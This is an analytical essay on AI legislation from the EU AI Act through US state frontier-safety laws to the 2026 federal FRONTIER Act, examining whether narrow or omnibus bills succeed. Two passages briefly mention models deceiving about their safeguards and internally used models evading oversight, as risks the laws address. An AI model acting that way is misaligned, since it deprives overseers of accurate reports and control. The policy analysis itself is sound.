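The Parliament gave way on live facial recognition. It had voted to ban the technology in public places, but the final law lets the police use it in some cases, such as searches for missing people or terrorist suspects. Amnesty International and other rights groups condemned these exceptions. The negotiators settled this issue and the rules on frontier models in the same round of talks, though that doesn't prove that they traded one for the other. The ban, which ethics groups cared about, lost more of its force than the clauses on frontier models did.

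The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, although the bill had nearly collapsed over its newest part, the rules on general-purpose AI models. By Leicht's argument about Christmas tree bills, the partners should have given up those rules to save the rest. Two things were different in Brussels. The Parliament itself wanted the rules and could refuse any deal without them, whereas an advocacy group has no vote. The rules also had support from more than one group, because publishers wanted the copyright duties and ethics groups wanted the companies to be accountable.

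The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, the core of the original proposal, did not start on schedule. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and businesses and several governments complained that the EU was burdening its own industry. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which became law in July 2026.

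| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing** | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| **AI in products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices** | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| **The Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models** | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amending law delayed older rules but also gave campaigners a popular new one by banning AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from model developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

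Safety advocates therefore gained more from this bundle than many of the people it was first meant to protect. Practical differences between the clauses may explain more of this than politics does. The model rules apply to a small number of companies, many of which helped to write the code of practice, while the high-risk rules apply to employers, banks and manufacturers across the continent. A union considering joining an omnibus bill could still conclude that its own clause is easier to delay, because many more businesses would have to obey it.

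### Two attempts at a federal privacy law

In the United States, the parties had disagreed for years about whether a national privacy law should preempt state laws, as Republicans wanted, and let people sue companies that broke it, as Democrats wanted. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise that would have replaced most state privacy laws and allowed some lawsuits. It would also have limited the data that companies could collect. Its civil-rights section, which was close to what ethics groups want from an AI law, would have banned companies from using personal data to discriminate and required large ones to assess the effects of their algorithms.

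A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022, which was further than any such bill had got before. Both opponents were Democrats from California. The bill would have overridden several privacy laws, including the California law that came out of Alastair Mactaggart's campaign. Newsom and the state's privacy agency also objected. That September Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, said the bill did not guarantee Californians the same protection as their own law. Cantwell thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The bill never reached the floor of either chamber.

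The compromise had won over most of the committee but not the people who controlled the next steps. In a simple vote count, the Republicans attracted by preemption would have far outweighed the few Californians who objected, but one of those Californians decided which bills the House would vote on.

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Their draft also combined preemption with lawsuits and civil-rights rules. In June the committee's leaders removed the rules on discrimination and algorithms to win more Republican support. Civil-rights groups withdrew their support and urged members to vote against the bill. House Republican leaders still opposed it, partly because it allowed lawsuits. On 27 June the committee cancelled its meeting on the bill minutes before it was due to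 start, and the bill went no further.

This was an attempt to save the privacy bill by cutting one partner's clause. Leicht expects the other partners to keep quiet when frontier-safety clauses are cut. The bill doesn't test that prediction, because the civil-rights groups were objecting to the loss of their own clause. The bill does show that cutting a clause can lose the support of one side of an alliance without winning over the other. The safety movement could also threaten to leave, but legislators would take the threat less seriously because fewer of them depend on its members' votes.

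The leaders of the House committee did get one privacy rule into law that year. Their narrow bill barred data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, from selling sensitive data to China, Russia and other adversaries. The House passed it 414 to 0 in March 2024, and it became law in the same foreign-aid package as the TikTok measure. The bill avoided disputes over preemption and civil rights because it had no clauses on either. It also left out nearly all the domestic privacy protections in the larger bills.

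### What five chosen cases can support

| Law or bill | Why the subjects shared a bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Telecommunications Act** | Members added indecency rules to a popular bill | Became law; the Supreme Court struck down most of the indecency rules |
| **TikTok law** | House leaders attached a stalled measure to urgent foreign aid | Became law; the president delayed enforcement |
| **Bill C-27** | The government wanted one framework for privacy and AI | Died in committee |
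| **EU AI Act** | Lawmakers extended a pending law to a new technology | Became law; the original high-risk rules came later than planned |
| **Privacy bills** | The parties exchanged preemption for rights to sue, with civil-rights rules added | Neither reached a floor vote |

Three of the five combined bills became law, but this sample is too small and too selective to show how often such bills succeed. Even if the five were a random sample of all such bills, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. They are not a random sample, because they are well known for having passed or for having failed after years of public argument. The list omits the many combined bills that failed unnoticed.

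Nobody can rerun the cases with the subjects separated, either. The closest comparison is the data-broker rule, which passed while the privacy bills failed, but it was also far less ambitious. The institutions also differed. Canada's government chose what went into its bill, the European Parliament could refuse a deal, and the Speaker of the US House could decline to hold a vote.

The EU AI Act kept its rules on advanced models, so negotiators do not always sacrifice such rules to save a broader law. A prominent and controversial technology measure can also pass as part of a larger bill, as the TikTok law did.

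The table also suggests that a combined bill is more likely to pass if its central part has strong support of its own. The three that passed had at their centre telephone competition, foreign aid, and a European product-safety law that all the institutions wanted. In Canada and in the American privacy bills, the central parts were themselves in dispute. This fits Krutz's finding that most successful omnibus bills have a nucleus, but such a pattern is easy to find in five cases whose outcomes are already known. A fairer test would compare many AI bills from similar legislatures in the same years, classifying each as narrow or broad before checking which ones passed.

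## Narrow and broad AI bills in the American states

US state legislatures have considered enough AI bills since 2024 to allow a rough version of that test. California, New York and Illinois passed narrow laws on frontier models, while Colorado and Connecticut tried much wider ones. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and Connecticut needed three attempts to pass one. Narrow bills therefore have the better record so far, although in 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed California's narrow bill, SB 1047, and Colorado's governor signed the wider law.

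### California's second attempt

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend rules for frontier models, and Senator Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. According to Transformer, the group mostly recommended measures Newsom had just rejected but hardly discussed legal liability.

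SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, follow them, and report critical incidents to the state. One of these duties is to disclose when they catch a model being deceptive about how well its safeguards work, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* described this duty as a world first.

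Legislators weakened the bill by raising the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. Shortly before the final votes, they also removed independent audits, which would not have started until 2030. Illinois restored the audits a year later, but neither state revived SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
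|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety plan and follow it** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Report serious incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Pay for an outside audit** | Every year from 2026 | No | Every year from 2028 |
| **Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | No |

Companies had less reason to fight SB 53, which created no new liability for harm caused by AI and exempted all but the largest firms. Most of those firms already published safety policies, though inconsistently, and had signed the European Union's code of practice. They still lobbied against the bill, mostly in private. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

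After the final vote on SB 53, the supporters Wiener's office quoted were mainly researchers and company founders, along with Common Sense Media and the philanthropic group Omidyar Network. It quoted no actors or union leaders. A press release doesn't list every supporter, but SB 53 seems to have passed without a celebrity campaign like SB 1047's.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 without its ban on releasing dangerous models, which Governor Hochul removed. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

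The main dispute was over the audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The audits survived, perhaps because auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its plan completely and still release a risky model.

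The fines are also small. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing.

Accounts differ on whether Illinois was the first state to require any audit. Dougherty reported that New York requires one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent requirement in New York or California. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York originally passed a similar requirement, so Hochul's revision may have removed it.

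The Illinois law also stops cities and counties from regulating AI. If this ban is as broad as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes, Chicago could not copy New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The safety bill therefore limited what labour and ethics groups could win, without giving them anything in return. Leicht's federal deal would have done the same on a much larger scale.

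### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 dealt with one kind of harm, discrimination, though lawyers often call it the first comprehensive AI law in the country. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that companies had a duty to prevent these systems from discriminating. Companies also had to assess the systems' impact. The law was broad because it applied to many businesses. It contained no frontier-safety clause, so its history can't show whether such a clause would survive in an omnibus bill.

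Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. After a lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and it gives those people some rights. It takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

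Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes Colorado's retreat to growing concern about overregulation. It cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. The delayed EU rules, like the original Colorado law, cover high-risk uses.

### Connecticut's two failures

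Connecticut's SB 2 was closer to the omnibus bill that Rob Wiblin had in mind. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, introduced it in 2024 mainly to prevent AI from discriminating in areas such as employment, health care and housing. It would also have made it a crime to spread deceptive AI content in elections or nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it 24 to 12 on party lines, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) from the Connecticut Business and Industry Association, the state's main business lobby.

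Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, said he would veto the bill, and the House never voted on it. Maroney promised to return with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition", as Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reported.

In 2025 the Senate made SB 2 much weaker by cutting rules on general-purpose AI and many of the duties on companies that develop or use AI, according to CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025). Leicht would have expected the Senate to cut the rules on general-purpose AI, but it also cut many of the bill's other regulations. The weaker bill passed 32 to 4. Lamont still threatened a veto, and the House again declined to vote. Speaker Matt Ritter said he would gladly call a vote if Maroney reached a deal with the governor's office, according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations;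 Gov. Lamont might veto them*.

Maroney told Pluribus News that he regretted not building a bigger coalition. His bill had ample support in the Senate, where it passed 32 to 4, but he also needed the governor's support, and his coalition partners could not win it.

Legislators passed some parts of SB 2 separately that year, making sexual deepfakes a crime and funding AI education, according to CT Mirror (2025). A coalition partner with a popular clause can take it out of a failing omnibus bill and pass it elsewhere, but the partners with controversial clauses then lose an ally.

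### How SB 5 passed

In 2026 Maroney gave up on a general law against algorithmic discrimination and concentrated on employment, chatbots and whistleblowers. He also added proposals from Lamont's bills, including limits on children's use of social media and a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies could test products under looser rules. CT Mirror observed that by agreeing to this, Lamont tied the fate of his proposals to Maroney's. Attorney General William Tong had backed many of Maroney's ideas from the start of the session.

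The new bill, SB 5, passed the Senate by 32 to 4, the same margin as the year before, and the House by 131 to 17. The added provisions therefore did little to change the Senate count, but they helped win over the governor. Once he agreed, House leaders were willing to hold a vote.

On 6 May the technology trade association NetChoice (2026) asked Lamont to veto SB 5. It suggested passing the training and research provisions in a separate bill and waiting for Congress before regulating companies. That would have kept the parts business liked and removed the rest. Lamont signed the whole bill three weeks later.

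### What SB 5 contains

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) lists 39 sections. Sixteen of them put new duties on companies or employers:

- **Frontier models (one section):** protection for employees who report catastrophic risks.
- **Companion chatbots (three sections):** reminders that the user is talking to an AI, referrals to crisis services, and a ban on offering minors a chatbot that could encourage self-harm.
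- **Employment (eight sections):** notice when software plays a substantial part in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers cannot use the software as a defence against a discrimination claim.
- **AI-made content (one section):** hidden data in AI-generated media to show where it came from, for services with more than a million monthly users.
- **Layoffs (one section):** disclosure of whether a mass layoff is related to AI.
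- **Social media (one section):** parental consent before minors see personalised feeds, and health warnings.
- **Subscriptions (one section):** clear terms before a consumer pays for an AI service.

The other 23 sections mostly cover education, training, research, economic development and the state's own use of AI. The election-deepfake rules of 2024 are gone, so the disinformation groups got a rule on the origin of media but none on election campaigns.

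The frontier section defines a catastrophic risk much as the narrow laws do, as the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The definition applies only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Developers may not punish employees for reporting such a danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also let their risk staff report anonymously and brief their directors every quarter.

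SB 5 does not require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out. The highest fine for breaking the whistleblower rules is $1,000 per violation, or 0.0002 per cent of $500 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, which is a more serious threat.

### Who fought for which part

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) summarises the testimony on SB 5. Unions mostly spoke about employment and collective bargaining. Technology trade groups, including NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress, opposed the whole bill. The report names no national AI safety organisation.

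| Part of the bill | Who spoke for it | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier whistleblowers** | The teachers' union AFT Connecticut; Connecticut Voices for Children; a student group at Brown University | CCIA, NetChoice and CBIA | Kept, with limits that CBIA had sought |
| **Automated employment decisions** | Unions; a state commission on women and children | CBIA, restaurants, banks, hospitals, colleges and staffing firms | Kept, without a duty to explain decisions or a right for workers to sue |
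| **Protection of state employees' union contracts** | The Connecticut AFL-CIO and other unions | The state's administrative services department | Removed |
| **Companion chatbots** | Senate Democrats, a national teachers' union and Lamont | CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress | Kept |
| **Marks on AI-made content** | A professor of digital media | CCIA, Chamber of Progress and hospitals | Replaced by the rule on hidden data |
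| **Outside verification of AI systems** | Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers | CBIA | Added as a pilot programme |
| **Training and education** | Colleges, teachers and business groups | No major group | Mostly kept |

The unions lost the clause that was most clearly theirs, which would have prevented the use of AI from interfering with state employees' existing contracts. Several unions wanted to go further and make employers bargain over AI. The administrative services department warned that the clause could delay its modernisation, and the Senate removed it. The governor's office also removed a duty to give workers a brief explanation of an adverse decision, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*.

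The frontier clause survived these negotiations despite industry's objections. This is only slight evidence against Leicht's forecast that industry money would remove such clauses. California had already protected whistleblowers at frontier developers, so companies had little reason to spend money on removing this clause. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) says that the lobby had helped to limit the clause to frontier developers, cap the fines and rule out private lawsuits. A requirement for audits or pre-release testing would have been a much better test of the forecast.

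### Comparing the results

| Bill | Subjects | Main supporters | Main opponents | Outcome | Safety provisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Catastrophic risk; public computing | Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action | Technology companies, mostly in private | Signed in September 2025 | Published plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
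| **New York RAISE Act** | Catastrophic risk | Alex Bores, its author | Leading the Future, which later campaigned against Bores | Signed in late 2025 after the governor weakened it | Published plans and incident reports |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Catastrophic risk; a bar on local AI rules | The Secure AI Project, OpenAI and Anthropic | TechNet, over audits | Signed in July 2026 | Published plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, annual audits |
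| **Colorado AI Act** | Discrimination in important decisions | Democratic leaders backed the 2026 replacement | Industry critics of the 2024 law | Signed in 2024, replaced in 2026 | It never had any |
| **Connecticut SB 2** | Discrimination, deepfakes, training and, in 2025, general-purpose AI | Maroney and Senate Democrats | Lamont, CBIA and the Consumer Technology Association | Passed the Senate in 2024 and 2025, but got no House vote | None became law |
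| **Connecticut SB 5** | Seven regulated subjects; training; the state's own use of AI | Maroney, Lamont and, with reservations, unions | NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress; CBIA on some parts | Signed in May 2026 | Whistleblower protection |

The fairest comparisons are between bills in the same state. In California, Wiener wrote two narrow bills, and the same governor vetoed the stronger one and signed the weaker one. In Connecticut, Maroney wrote three broad bills, and the same governor blocked two and signed the third after his office helped negotiate its terms. Breadth changed little in either state, so it can't explain why the later bills succeeded. In both states, the successful bill relied more on disclosure than the earlier ones did, and the governor had more influence over it.

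But weakening a bill was not enough by itself. Lamont rejected SB 2 in 2025 even after the Senate had removed much of it. By the time he signed SB 5 a year later, the bill included his own proposals and public concern about chatbots and children had grown. It is unclear which of these changes mattered most.

We can learn even less about breadth by comparing states. Illinois passed its narrow law two years after Colorado passed its broad one, and by then Illinois legislators could copy laws from California and New York. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a reason to support matching rules in several large states. Governor Pritzker of Illinois said publicly that he wanted states to act because Congress had not, whereas Governor Lamont of Connecticut had long worried about the effect of regulation on business.

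Breadth probably does make a bill harder to pass or keep when it means regulating more businesses. In Connecticut, at least nine business groups or employers opposed the employment rules or asked to narrow them. They included restaurants, banks, hospitals and providers of care for the elderly, none of which would train a frontier model. An omnibus bill that includes such rules also takes on their opponents. A frontier-safety law affects only a handful of companies, and two of them supported the one in Illinois.

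By contrast, SB 5's sweeteners gave some of the bill's critics a reason to oppose a veto. CBIA disliked the employment rules but strongly supported the training programmes. NetChoice also liked some of these programmes but asked for a veto anyway.

Breadth might also explain why SB 5 has the weakest frontier rules of the four laws that contain any. The frontier section was one of 39, and negotiators had many other subjects to settle. They may also have seen little need to repeat California's requirements, since anyone can read the safety plans that companies publish there. Or few people may have been asking for stronger rules, as no national safety groups appear in the committee's report.

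### Many narrow bills at once

California regulates most of what SB 5 covers without an omnibus AI law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state has laws on companion chatbots, the origin of AI-made media and personalised feeds for minors. It has also changed its employment or civil-rights rules to cover automated decisions, and its privacy agency has issued regulations on them. Together with SB 53, these measures cover five of the seven subjects SB 5 regulates, and California's frontier rules are stronger than SB 5's.

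Introducing bills separately also limits the damage when one fails. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed AB 1064, the bill on children's use of chatbots. If both had been in one bill, he might have vetoed the safety rules too. The child-safety groups won new laws the next year, as safety advocates had done after the veto of SB 1047.

An omnibus bill might have forced Newsom to accept the chatbot rules in 2025 to get SB 53. But including SB 53 would have put little pressure on him, because he had already shown he was willing to veto a frontier-safety bill.

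Safety advocates and their partners can still support one another's bills, but this depends on trust, because a group can stop helping once its own bill has passed. Even a loyal partner may have little influence left by then, as happened with SAG-AFTRA in 2024.

Separate bills also do less for a group that keeps losing. After the ethics groups' AB 2930 failed, an agency wrote some of California's rules on automated decisions. Connecticut is a partial example of how a package can help. Maroney's rules on AI in employment passed once the package included Lamont's bills, but by then the rules required notices instead of audits or impact assessments.

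Session length also matters. California's legislators can work on bills until September, but Connecticut's 2024 session ended on 8 May, which left less time to pass a separate bill on each subject. Even so, Connecticut passed its 2026 privacy rules in a companion bill, SB 4, rather than in SB 5.

No omnibus bill in these states clearly forced a governor to accept a safety rule he would otherwise have vetoed. Lamont's office negotiated SB 5 before he signed it, and its frontier clause was mild enough that he might well have signed that clause as a separate bill.

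## The fight over federal preemption

Congress can override any of these state laws, narrow or broad. Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to do so several times since 2025, and many of the groups Rob Wiblin wanted in one alliance have worked well together to block these attempts. But the choice between narrow and omnibus bills depends more on whether these groups can also agree on a law and get it passed.

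### Stopping the moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass without the usual 60 votes. State legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Their reasons differed. State officials wanted to keep their power to make laws, while most advocacy groups wanted to protect state laws or bills of their own. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children online and about her state's musicians, whom a 2024 Tennessee law protects against AI imitations of their voices.

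Blackburn negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort in the Senate. She then turned against the deal and moved to delete the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

That margin exaggerates the alliance's strength, because Cruz himself voted with the majority once he knew he would lose. Party leaders also needed to pass the rest of the budget bill within days, which was easier without the moratorium. Leicht expected negotiators to save popular bills by cutting frontier-safety clauses, but in this case they cut a clause that the industry wanted.

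### The administration acts without Congress

Five months later, President Trump tried to achieve some of the same things through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband programme.

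A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out within days of the order. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's original AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this either.

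The administration had more success with a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had written a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 a White House office told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, though the letter may not have been the only reason. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. A coalition organised to win votes in Congress could do little about private pressure on a state legislature.

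### A broad bill from the right

Blackburn had defended state laws partly because Congress had passed nothing to replace them. In March 2026 she released a discussion draft of a replacement, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It combined a duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm with rules on children's online safety, protection against unauthorised digital replicas, reports on jobs lost to AI, audits for political bias, a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, and the repeal of Section 230. It would also have preempted state laws on digital replicas and on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

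This list overlaps heavily with Wiblin's. Actors, child-safety campaigners, AI safety advocates and people worried about jobs could each find something they wanted in it. A conservative Republican compiled it, so a broad AI bill need not be the left-wing project Dean Ball feared.

Several parts of Blackburn's draft already had supporters as separate bills. SAG-AFTRA and the recording industry wanted federal rules on digital replicas, and many parents' groups wanted the rules on children's safety. But a group that supports one clause doesn't necessarily support the whole bill, and the draft's repeal of Section 230 would have threatened every large online platform. The draft also lacked a must-pass measure at its centre, which most of the successful omnibus bills in Krutz's study had. In its framework of the same month, the White House called instead for a "minimally burdensome national standard".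 Congress did not enact the draft.

### The Great American AI Act

Two House members came closer to the deal Leicht had proposed, which would trade preemption for safety rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks, according to Bullock. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, with the support of two more members from each party.

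The main safety rules would have applied to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains. Licensed independent auditors would have checked every six months whether each company was following its plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also gave CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years.

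California, New York and Illinois already had similar rules, but Bullock thought federal ones would work better because federal officials could fill in the details. He pointed out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to make it publish a better one. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Under the draft, federal officials could have set minimum standards for safety plans and revoked auditors' licences.

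Bullock also found two serious gaps in the draft. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a developer could create a grave danger without breaking any law. And a company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act on the auditor's findings.

In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would have applied. Trahan's office acknowledged that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be preempted. A Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data would also be preempted, as would part of another Californian law on watermarks.

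Bullock expected courts to read the clause more broadly, because the draft counted training, fine-tuning and safety decisions before release as development. He drew a comparison with the Supreme Court's rejection of a Californian ban on selling certain pork, which in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, a state law on how chatbots treat children might be invalid if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly cover Texas's AI law and the law that replaced the Colorado AI Act.

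He was even more concerned about future laws. He expected that, as models became more dangerous, states would pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would have prevented them.

The draft was also a kind of omnibus bill. Its 45 sections covered school curricula, job training, cybersecurity, fraud and research as well as frontier models. One section dealt with labour-market data, and the AFL-CIO had praised legislation on that subject in April. But Liz Shuler, the federation's president, rejected "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The added sections did little for the federation, which stood to lose more from preemption than it would gain from them.

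### The campaign against the draft

The advocacy group ARI began running advertisements in Trahan's home state a few days before the draft came out. The advertisements urged her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", Roll Call reported. According to Leicht, the campaign did not mention the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. ARI's president, Brad Carson, made the more sober argument that the draft would turn existing state laws from a minimum standard into a maximum.

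On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned Congress that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court. Two days later, Demand Progress sent its letter from more than 130 groups. The groups argued that only the states were protecting people from AI, and that the few regulatory laws the states had passed were deliberately consistent with one another, so the "patchwork" of conflicting rules that the industry complained about did not exist.

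The three frontier-safety laws fit that description fairly well. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But that count doesn't show how many of the laws impose conflicting duties on the same company. CCIA's economist also estimated, under the association's own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

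The campaigners exaggerated too. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress's education fund said the draft would stop the only laws that protect people from pornographic deepfakes, chatbots that flirt with children, and automated decisions about health and jobs. Many of those laws regulate the use of AI, which the draft left to the states. The claim has some basis on Bullock's reading of the clause, because courts might have struck down laws on use that forced companies to change how they train their models.

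Trahan also lacked support in her own party. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two large technology associations supported the draft, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from labour, civil society and parts of the industry.

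Leicht liked the draft but thought it was unlikely to pass anyway. He worried more about the effect of the advertisements on other politicians who might combine strong safety rules with something the alliance disliked. He thought the safety groups risked acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat" because they had committed themselves so firmly to their partners.

### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte responded by narrowing the bill. As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They split it by subject and put the frontier-safety rules in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. The July terms in this table come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

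| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | Frontier safety, jobs, education, cybersecurity, fraud and research | Frontier safety |
| **Developers that need a safety plan** | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years |
| **Audits** | Every six months | Every year, plus continuous assessment of the very largest developers |
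| **State laws it would preempt** | Laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports |
| **State laws it would leave alone** | General laws and rules on the use of AI | The same, with explicit protection for laws on minors and on states' own use of AI |

The act also came closer than any of the state laws to SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's model, even one used only internally, after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

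No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. In June, the Commerce Department's use of export controls had effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. Bullock saw this as evidence that the government needed a proper legal procedure for such decisions. An emergency power is still narrower than SB 1047's ban, which would have applied before release and did not require the danger to be imminent.

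Some of the act's definitions could weaken it. A developer with almost no revenue would not need a safety plan, however much it spent on research, so a company could build a very capable model without a plan if it did not yet have a product to sell. For the largest developers, outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they valued its benefits differently.

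Bullock had predicted that most safety advocates would support a bill, or at least stop opposing it, if it preempted only the subjects it regulated. The response to the FRONTIER Act largely matches his prediction. In *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called the act by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Nathan Calvin, now of Encode, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft, though he thought important problems remained. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for". Samuel Hammond, who had warned of a much broader law after the veto of SB 1047, praised it for leaving the rest of the industry alone.

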